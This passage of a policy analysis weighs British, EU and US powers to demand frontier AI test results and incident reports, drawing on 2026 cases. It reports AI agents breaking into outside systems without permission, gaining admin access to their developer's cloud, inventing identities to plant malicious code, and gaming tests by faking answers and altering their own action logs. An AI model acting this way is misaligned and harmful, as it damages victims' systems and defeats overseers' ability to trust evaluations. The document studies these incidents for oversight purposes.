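A power to require results would have had a better chance of working. The June order, as the open letter describes it, restricted the models and did not mention reports about them. A foreign government with access to a model can use it to find weaknesses in other people's software, which it cannot do with a table of scores. Politico's sources said the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, a concern that applies mainly to use of the models. Anthropic also published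 its simulation results while the model stayed in the United States, so at least some results could evidently be shared abroad.

But Anthropic had chosen which results to publish, and Washington could object to the disclosure of the rest. American export law can cover technical information as well as products. The transcript of a successful cyber-attack may include a working method, and a biology test may include answers that would help someone make a weapon. AISI would also need these records most to check a score. A developer's files may also contain findings from American government testers, which Washington might regard as its own. In September the administration was already refusing to publish its framework for reviewing models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

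The objection might apply regardless of how dangerous the material is. One reason the senior official gave Politico was "Because they're American companies", which applies to a company's test records as much as to its models. If American officials want to see everything first, they could ask a company to withhold both.

A statute could reduce the conflict by letting AISI ask for a developer's scores, settings and scoring rules first and for transcripts later. It could also allow a short extension while American officials completed their review. AISI would then get some evidence quickly and the rest late, perhaps after launch. A late report would still be useful for a model confined to American users, but AISI would have less time to warn anyone about a model about to go on sale in Britain.

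### If the company had kept the model out of Britain

Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of Britain, so a power that applied only to models on sale there would not have covered it. That gap would be serious because someone using a model in another country can still attack a British hospital over the internet, and a company could avoid the duty to disclose by delaying its British launch.

Parliament could close part of the gap by defining a model as the underlying network instead of the product built on it. Under that definition, if Fable 5.1 was on sale in Britain, AISI could have demanded all the test results for the network that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share, including tests with the safeguards relaxed. Under a narrower definition, Anthropic could have complied fully by supplying the results for Fable 5.1 alone.

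Alternatively, the duty could apply to any frontier developer that does business in Britain, whichever models it sells there. This would suit a power to require test results, since a company can report on a model without releasing it. Requiring access to the model itself would demand much more, because the company would have to let foreign officials use a model it had decided to keep in its own country. A company with no British business could ignore either demand with little consequence, and even one with British customers might refuse if it doubted that Britain could enforce a penalty abroad.

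### How much bargaining power Britain has

Britain could not force a company to hand over a model that Washington wanted to hold back, so it would have to bargain. The bluntest threat would be to bar the company from selling in Britain. The company presumably values those sales, but a ban would hurt Britain as well. In his October speech, Narayan said that frontier AI had helped to find and fix more than a thousand vulnerabilities in two government pilots, and a ban could take such tools away from the people defending public services. American suppliers would also be hard to replace. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that five American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power. A fine for withholding test results is a more believable threat than a ban.

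A large market has not guaranteed quick access either. The European Union has several times as many people as Britain, but its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was not testing Mythos 5 until September, after a process that began in the spring, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. AISI evaluated an earlier Mythos model in April and had access to both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release in June.

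AISI's expertise is the most likely reason for this head start. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But this expertise mainly gives the companies a reason to cooperate. The White House also benefits when AISI finds flaws in models that Americans use, but in September it evidently thought this less important than reviewing the models first.

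Diplomacy may have done more to restore access. Narayan described talks at the United Nations and at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* credited the minister's lobbying with the reversal. That may be right, but American policy was also shifting for other reasons. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, and the decision to restore AISI's access may have been part of the same change.

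Britain can lose access it won through diplomacy. Narayan said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Burnham has since tried to strengthen Britain's position by opening AISI's expertise to other countries and promising to put AI at the top of the agenda for its 2027 G20 presidency, according to the Prime Minister's Office. If several governments came to rely on AISI's tests, Washington would upset more of its allies by shutting the institute out.

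A statute could give British negotiators something specific to ask for, such as American consent to the confidential transfer of test records. It could also antagonise the White House. In September Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", and he might see a British law aimed at American companies the same way. A law limited to existing test results would be easier to defend to him than one that demanded the models.

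### Chinese open-weight models

Even if the Americans cooperated fully, a British power would not reach a Chinese developer that has no business in Britain and puts its models online for anyone to download. Critics can fairly ask why Parliament should burden the companies that already cooperate when a dangerous model could come from one that does not. The Americans' planned security review leaves a similar gap because, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), it applies only to closed models.

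AISI can already test open-weight models after release, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* confirms that it does so where relevant. The American government has done the same with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in an evaluation published in September 2025 (cited in Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). Outside researchers can examine these models too, an advantage that the signatories of an open letter quoted by Willison emphasise. But AISI does not have the developer's own results or any time to study the model before criminals can download it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a warning after release is much less useful than one before it.

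The objection is also wrong to imply that all open-weight models come from China. Meta and Nvidia develop open-weight models in the United States, and a duty on companies that do business in Britain could cover these models before release, when a warning is most useful. It could also cover a Chinese company with a British subsidiary.

Partial coverage can still give early warning about developers that remain out of reach. Suppose a closed American model can carry out a new kind of cyber-attack in March, and an open Chinese model can do the same by September. If AISI gets the American company's results in March, hospitals and banks would have six months to prepare before anyone could download a model with that ability, even if Britain had no power over the Chinese developer and could not stop either release. AISI would get little warning if open models caught up with closed ones, because anyone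 could already download a model with the same abilities.

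## How late authorities learned of the 2026 AI agent incidents

AISI also gets less warning when developers are slow to notice that something has gone wrong or to tell anyone. In 2026 it emerged that AI agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission, mostly during tests.

| Incident | Event | Developer noticed | Authority told | Made public |
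|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Main attack 8–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face, which did not know the source; any notice from OpenAI unknown | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's Claude at three organisations | From April; exact dates unknown | 24 July | Unknown | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini, during a test | May | Unknown | Unknown | Confirmed in September |
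| Meta model, during a test | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 6 August |
| OpenAI agent on an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unknown | 10 September | Date unknown; public by October |

### How long developers took to notice

Each delay consists of the time a developer took to notice the event and the time it then took to tell anyone. A reporting duty can directly shorten only the second part, because a developer cannot report an event it has not noticed.

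The record is fullest for the attack on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) dates the start of the main attack to 8 July and its peak to 11–13 July. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers and that it had told law enforcement agencies (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI had an internal alert on 19 July, found evidence against its own agents on 20 July and publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July. It took twelve days to notice the attack and one day to tell the public, so a 24-hour deadline for reporting it to an authority would have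 gained almost nothing.

Anthropic took much longer to notice. It began searching its test records on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement and had found three breaches by the next day, the earliest from April, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On 27 July it notified the affected organisations, except one it could not reach. The two it reached had not noticed anything either. Anthropic published its account on 30 July, which mentions no notice to a public authority. Under a 24-hour rule, an authority would have known by 25 July, five days before the public but about 12 to 16 weeks after the oldest breach. By October ITPro counted four versions of Claude that had breached outside systems, so at least one more case came to light after the July search.

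The Australian government learned of the Medicare incident twelve weeks after it happened, but it is unclear when OpenAI found out. A reporting duty would have eliminated nearly all of the delay if OpenAI knew in June, but would have shortened it by a few days at most if OpenAI found out in September. Infosecurity Magazine quoted Neal Swaelens, chief executive of Manifold Security, as saying that the case took months "to be detected and disclosed". His account suggests that slow detection was at least part of the problem. He argued that a reporting rule would have little effect unless companies also monitored their agents as they ran.

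The same uncertainty affects Google, whose breach became public between three and five months after it happened. For Meta, only the date of disclosure is known.

Reporting can still speed up detection indirectly, because companies learn from one another's reports what to look for. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI had published, and found the breaches within two days. Meta disclosed its case a week after Anthropic did. According to eWEEK, it happened during testing by Irregular, the security firm that was also Anthropic's partner in the tests that went wrong. If an authority had received Anthropic's report on 25 July, it could have asked Irregular's other clients to check their records. If Google noticed its breach in May or June, a confidential report then might have prompted OpenAI and Anthropic to look several weeks earlier.

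AISI also recorded unauthorised actions by agents in its own tests. They occurred in runs on 25–28 July and were public by 6 August. In the worst case, eWEEK reported, an agent invented online identities to try to get malicious code accepted into a real software project. AISI evidently reviewed its runs within days, but OpenAI's announcement had by then given every tester a reason to check.

A reporting duty could also discourage companies from looking for incidents if the deadline runs from the moment they become aware of one. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs voluntarily, and a company that expected a fine for whatever it found might have reviewed fewer. Parliament could make the deadline run from when a company should have noticed the incident, or require developers to keep and review the records of their most dangerous tests. Either measure would do more to prevent long delays like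 those of 2026 than a tighter deadline.

### What OpenAI had seen before July

OpenAI saw early signs of trouble but did not make them public at the time. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by agents under test, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI described both episodes in a technical report on 26 August and conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

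If the law had required companies to report near misses within 24 hours, an authority would have heard about the June alert by 28 June, ten days before the main attack began. It could have heard about the first signs in May. Among incidents with known dates, this is by far the most time a reporting duty could have gained.

The warning might still have had no effect. The staff who let the test continue would have been unlikely to report the alert if the law had left that decision to them. A definition of a reportable incident based on observable facts, such as any unauthorised use of the internet by a model under test, would have covered the alert regardless of their judgement, but it would also generate many trivial reports. The authority would have had ten days to recognise that this report mattered and to persuade OpenAI to stop the test, because it would have had no power to order a stop.

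The definition also has to cover incidents that harm nobody outside the company. Axios reported that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's own cloud systems on 19 July. A duty that applied only when outsiders were harmed would not have covered this incident, even though the incident bears directly on whether developers can control their models.

### Test results and incident reports

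A power to require test results would probably have revealed none of these breaches before the developer noticed them, even though most happened during evaluations. Unlike incident reports, test results cover only what the tester chose in advance to measure, such as how many hacking challenges a model can solve.

Anthropic's three breaches occurred in six of the 141,006 runs it searched, or about one in 23,500. A table of scores would not have revealed them. The transcripts contained the evidence, and AISI could in principle have found it before Anthropic did if it had demanded every transcript and had enough staff to search them. But Anthropic had the same transcripts for about three months and missed the breaches.

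In the Hugging Face case, the test scores could have been misleading. OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to investigate. Forlini reported that they found the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task in the test without solving it properly. A high score would therefore have been weak evidence of the skill the test was meant to measure. The agents also altered the records of their actions so that the scoring program would accept their answers. If Parliament gives AISI the power to require test results, it should also require developers to keep the raw logs where the model under test cannot change them.

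Meta's and Google's scores would have been no more informative unless each company had already connected its scores with a breach. If the Medicare agent was doing ordinary work rather than being tested, there would have been no test result to disclose. A duty to report incidents would cover all five cases if the law defined an incident broadly enough, but only once the developers knew about them.

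It is difficult to define which incidents developers must report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that American state laws may not have obliged OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, because most of their categories require physical injury or enormous damage. The remaining category requires, among other things, that the model used deceptive techniques and that the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They point out that officials may need the report to find out whether those conditions are met. They would instead require a report when an event is unexpected, shows advanced ability in a dangerous field or reveals a security failure. This would cover far more incidents, and they accept that such broad coverage is reasonable only if each report takes little effort.

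Arnold and Llerena also list questions that a useful report should answer, including what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long the breach lasted before anyone detected it and whether the company had seen anything similar before. A company could not answer all of these immediately. OpenAI did not say in its first statement what data the agents had accessed or how long they had been inside Hugging Face's systems, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A week later OpenAI (2026) added that its models had also used accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more during other evaluations. The law would therefore need to require updates as well as a first notice.

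A power to require test records would help most when AISI knows of an incident but lacks the details. Forlini noted that even OpenAI's 37-page report left out the instructions the company had given the agents. OpenAI also limited METR and Redwood's examination to the events of 7–13 July, which excluded the June alert. With such a power, AISI could have responded to an incident report by demanding the instructions, the transcripts and the earlier alerts.

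### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Politicians in both countries had to ask for information after the event. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI to request a briefing. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask what reporting requirements covered such incidents, whether he considered them adequate, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

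The government plans to tighten incident reporting through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it introduced in November 2025, well before these incidents. The Bill amends 2018 regulations that require some digital companies and operators of essential services, such as energy, water and health, to report cyber incidents. They currently have to report an incident within 72 hours, and only if it has had an adverse effect, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill Progresses Through Parliament*. The Bill would also cover incidents capable of having one. Organisations would have to send both their regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. The Bill would also extend the rules to larger data centres, companies that manage other firms' IT and suppliers that a regulator designates as critical, according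 to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025).

As introduced, the Bill did not specifically require AI developers to report what their agents do to other people's systems. In February 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative shadow minister, moved an amendment that would have required incident reports to identify new kinds of failure involving autonomous systems, even where someone had prevented the harm (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). This would have covered some near misses, but the reports would still have come from the organisations the Bill regulates, such as hospitals and power companies.

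The Bill passed the Commons on 16 June and went through committee in the Lords in early September (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2025). Peers used it to propose much stronger measures. Lord Tarassenko tabled three amendments on statutory powers for AISI (Mondaq, *Digital Explainer*). Others wanted ministers to be able to shut down AI systems and data centres as a last resort, but the Cabinet Office rejected this, arguing that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" (Mondaq, 2026). Ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security (Howse, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, 2026).

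In his speech of 12 October, Narayan said the government would consider using the Bill to identify and report "serious incidents and near misses" and to ensure serious AI incidents could be properly reviewed. According to ITPro, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that incident reporting was "still only under consideration" and might apply only to the victims (the operators of essential services) and not to the AI companies.

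The incidents of 2026 support her criticism. Hugging Face reported its breach before OpenAI knew about it, so victims' reports have some value, but Hugging Face could not name the developer. The two organisations that heard from Anthropic had noticed nothing, so they could not have reported anything. A British reporting duty on operators of essential services would not have covered Hugging Face or Australia's Medicare, because neither is an essential service in Britain.

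On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI incidents. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, its stated aim was to help the government understand how such incidents happen and prevent repeats, with further detail left to secondary legislation and consultation with industry. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece critical of the amendment, Smith (2026) read it as giving ministers far broader powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their models and impose sanctions if they refused. A developer could come within the Bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model.

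If Smith is right, the amendment goes well beyond incident reporting and would be stronger than a power to see existing test results. The regulations would determine how ministers used the amendment. Even then, a developer that had to report as a critical supplier might not have to disclose that an agent had broken into a company unconnected with British essential services.

The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Its summary of the Bill's new duties to notify customers covers digital service providers, managed service providers and data centre operators but does not mention AI developers.

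## The European Union's powers to demand information and test models

The European Union already has most of the powers that Smith saw in the British amendment. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable models to test them, keep records of the tests and give those records to the European Commission, the EU's executive, on request. The Commission, which acts through its AI Office, can also demand access to the model itself. The duties began in August 2025, and the power to enforce them followed on 2 August 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported.

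### Which models the Act covers

The Act applies to general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and places extra duties on those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to measure, the Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days, so the largest developers pass it easily. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business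 users. This addresses the problem AISI raised, that a computing threshold alone can miss dangerous systems.

Article 2 covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established, as Oxford Law Blogs (2025) noted. The exemptions for open-source models do not extend to those with systemic risk, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

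A model that a company never sells is harder to classify. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as on the market if its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. An exemption for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. However, the Act counts a system as put into service only if it is for use in the Union, so a model that only the company's staff in California use is probably outside the rules.

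Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic restricted to American organisations, is a difficult case for the same reason. If Fable 5.1 is on sale in Europe, the Commission could argue that the network the two products share is on the market too. The Commission has already taken a broad view of Anthropic's duties. When reporters asked about the company's cyber models, which were not yet available in the EU, a Commission spokesman pointed to Anthropic's commitment under an EU code of practice to assess and mitigate risks, according to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*.

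### The evidence a developer must keep

Article 53 requires developers to keep up-to-date technical documentation, including how they tested the model and what they found, and to give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI lists the contents. For a model with systemic risk, the documentation must describe the evaluation strategy in detail and give the results, the criteria and metrics, and the method for identifying the model's limitations. It must also describe any adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and any fine-tuning or other adaptation of the model.

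Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, so a company cannot avoid disclosing awkward results by choosing not to test. Developers must assess and reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

The Act does not clearly require testing by outsiders. The Portuguese newspaper ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that in November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the use of external experts as an obligation under the Act. But Article 55 does not mention outside experts. The explicit commitment to use them is in the EU's Code of Practice, so a company that has not signed the code can more easily argue that it does not have to use them.

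### The Code of Practice and the model report

The Code of Practice gives detail where the Act is vague. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must still show that they comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

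Under that chapter, a developer gives the AI Office a "model report" for each new model with systemic risk. In it, the developer describes the model, its versions and how it should behave, and explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what might change that judgement. The developer gives the results of the evaluations behind this judgement and explains how it ran and scored them, how it drew out the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with those of humans and other versions of the model. It also includes any available reports by outside evaluators and at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

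This is close to what an official needs to interpret a score, and British drafters could copy much of it. The random examples make it harder for a company to show only flattering ones, but they are of little use for finding rare failures. Anthropic's breaches occurred in six of 141,006 runs, so a random sample of five of those runs would include a breach only about once in 4,700 attempts.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the EU market. If the AI Office accepts that a company is acting in good faith, the company can supply a shorter interim report at launch and the full one up to 15 business days later. The company must update the report after a material change, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models. The AI Office may therefore receive the evidence on the day of release or up to three weeks later, whereas AISI has often had access to the model itself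 before release.

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires the company to make them. That exception could matter a great deal if the American government objected to the transfer of test records. The public receives only a summary, which the company publishes if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The company may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

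OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral are among the Code's signatories, according to Arab48. In the summer of 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but the AI Office cannot require it to follow the Code's format or deadlines.

### One request, from notice to fine

Suppose a company in Seattle with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion sells a model with systemic risk in Europe. The company rates the model's hacking ability as moderate in its model report, but the AI Office doubts this.

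The AI Office can choose to begin with what the Act calls a structured dialogue. Under *Article 91* of the Act, it can request the documentation that the company must keep and any other information necessary to assess whether the company complies with the Act. That could include the full transcripts of the hacking tests. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act sets no standard period for a reply. A company that needs longer must ask before the deadline and give reasons. Its lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

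The company replies on time but leaves out a batch of runs in which the model succeeded, and the AI Office notices the omission. The AI Office can now evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* permits an evaluation when the information supplied is insufficient, or when the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

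The European Commission can demand access to source code, model weights and the computers that host the model, at any level of access that the company's own employees have, according to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would track the evaluation. In 2023 British officials could only ask for weights and unlogged tests, and they did not get the weights.

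If the company refuses to hand over the weights, the Commission can open proceedings over the incomplete answer and the refusal of access. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for written observations of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. Outside lawyers and technical experts working for the company can read the Commission's file on confidential terms.

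Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the company if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this company, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

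This process could take years. The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine, and each formal step, such as a new request for information, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and it finds on first examination that the company has broken the rules. The Act therefore lets the Commission demand information, access models and block them, whereas a British power over existing test results would correspond only to the request of 1 March and a fine for answering it inadequately.

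### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His account is probably reliable because he writes as a representative of model developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, a Saturday.

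One set of requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, Mondaq reported. Some press accounts merged the two, giving the impression that the AI Office was questioning more than 30 companies about safety. The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said it had not written to every developer because it was already in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

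It is slightly uncertain whether the first requests were binding. Mätzler reported that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explained that, for some AI systems under the Act, a company may ignore a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading reply. But Article 91, which governs models, does not distinguish simple requests from binding ones. It states that the developer "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply. On that wording, the August requests were binding regardless of their title.

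The AI Office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. The date is unclear, and there may have been more than one round of questions. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, relaying Bloomberg, dates the questions to October, but Virkkunen told ECO and other newspapers in Lisbon that specific questions had gone out the previous Friday, 6 November. She wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had occurred in Europe.

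Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires. OpenAI apparently reported the Hugging Face attack before the end of August, according to an earlier story linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The EU therefore had a working reporting channel, which Britain lacked. But Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, partly because the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The reporting duty had not solved slow detection. The information power let the Commission ask follow-up questions, but only after the attacks were public.

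Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, called them the first test of the limits of the EU's rules. The Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, according to ETO's copy of the text, and most testing of a model before it goes on the market. The companies could rely on the second exemption if the agents ran on unreleased models. But that exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that arise during development. According to Newsit, Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment. The companies might also argue that the attacks took place before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

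Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected the Commission to open formal investigations of both companies in December or January, Newsit reported. But a Commission spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had not announced any fine. An investigation could worsen relations with Washington, since Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

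### Whether the EU can test what it can demand

British defenders of the voluntary system often argue that the EU has the legal power to test models but lacks the ability. In August Narayan called Britain's access to models before release "really, really unique", according to ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*.

The record supports him on testing before release. Until August the Commission depended on goodwill, much as AISI does, and had less of it. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic's Mythos remained unavailable. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos five months after AISI did. When the American order in June cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Virkkunen could only protest that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk",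 according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026).

The new powers do not guarantee that the AI Office will see models any earlier. Article 92 does not expressly allow the Commission to evaluate models before release, although *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the powers that way. The model report is due only at launch, so the AI Office may not know which unreleased model to ask for. No one has tested the powers against an American export order either. A company facing such an order would have the same reasons to obey Washington whether the competing demand came from Brussels or London.

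A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the EU's AI Office, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is its lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. But a panel of advisers cannot replace a permanent team like AISI's that tests one model after another. The Commission can hire outside evaluators, though the implementing regulation requires it to consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible protection against bias, but it may count against some of the most experienced evaluators, who gained their experience working for developers.

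The Act can be useful without an EU equivalent of AISI, because developers have to do most of the testing. The AI Office still needs people who can read the results critically and spot what is missing, but that takes fewer staff than testing every model independently. AISI already has the expertise to interpret developers' records, so it could probably make better use of a power to demand information than the AI Office can at present.

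### What Britain gains from the EU's rules

Some opponents of a British law argue that Britain already gets most of the benefit of the EU's rules, at no cost. Developers usually sell much the same model in Britain and the EU, so any evaluation or safeguard that the Act prompts also protects British users, and AISI can read whatever summary the company publishes.

The EU's powers do not give AISI the test results. Under Article 78 of the Act, as it stood before the July 2026 amendments (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 78 Confidentiality*), the Commission must protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, and must delete data once it no longer needs them. It may exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" only where necessary, and only if they have a confidentiality arrangement with the EU that guarantees adequate protection. The duty of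 confidentiality binds everyone involved in applying the Act, so Abate could not simply pass on what he learns to AISI.

AISI would struggle to meet these conditions, because it is not a regulator and has no statutory functions. Even if it qualified, the Commission could still refuse. The AI Office may request only the data it needs for its own tasks, so it could not easily question a company on Britain's behalf. It could still issue a warning, because Article 78 does not stop authorities from sharing warnings across borders. AISI might then learn that a model was dangerous without seeing the evidence.

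Parliament could give the Commission a more obvious counterpart by granting the information power to a regulator, or by making AISI a statutory body with regulatory functions and a strict duty of confidentiality. The two sides would still need to agree an arrangement, and the companies might object to it.

Britain would also depend on the EU's timing and priorities. A company that found the Act burdensome could release a model in Britain months before releasing it in the EU, and British customers would be using it before any EU report was due. When Virkkunen asked about the summer's incidents, she wanted to know which had happened in Europe. An EU official has no particular reason to ask about a British hospital.

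The most direct solution would be for AISI to ask the developer for the same report. The confidentiality rules do not stop a company from giving its own documents to another government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have committed to writing these reports for the AI Office, so a British duty to supply a copy would add little work beyond the secure transfer. The companies could still object to sharing their secrets more widely. AISI would need a broader power only for what the EU report leaves out, such as complete transcripts, and for models that the company has not released in Europe.

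## American rules on reporting test results

For about a year, the American government had much the same power that Parliament might give AISI. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to send the government the results of their own safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that mostly require summaries, and the federal government has gone back to voluntary arrangements.

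### Executive Order 14110

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only if a statute supports it. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from businesses to find out whether American industry can support the national defence. Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) required the Commerce Department to collect developers' training plans, their measures to protect model weights, and the results of their red-team tests.

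The duty to report tests was to have two stages. At first, companies had to report any red-team testing they had done on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. They also had to describe what they had done about the risks. This interim duty was very close to the narrow British power described earlier, since it covered only tests that a company had already run. Once the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had written guidance on red-teaming, companies would have to report their results in tests based on it.

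The order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The ten thousand chips that would reach the EU's threshold in 29 days would need about 290 days to reach this one. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations, which the same chips would reach in about seven hours.

The Commerce Department started collecting information before it had written a regulation. On 26 January 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it believed were building such models or planning to, according to the rule it proposed that September in the Federal Register (2024). The companies' answers are not public, because the Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish them unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence.

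The proposed rule would have required a company to tell the bureau each quarter about any training run above the threshold that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. The bureau would then have sent the company questions, including some about red-team results. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an answer that the bureau found incomplete, and seven days to clarify anything still unclear.

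Planned training would have triggered the notice, so the bureau could have learned of a model months before anyone could test it. Test results would have arrived more slowly. Suppose a company answered the bureau's questions in mid-May and finished testing a new model on 20 May. Its next notice would have been due on 15 July, and even if the bureau sent its questions that day, the company could have answered as late as 14 August, when the model might already have been on sale for two months.

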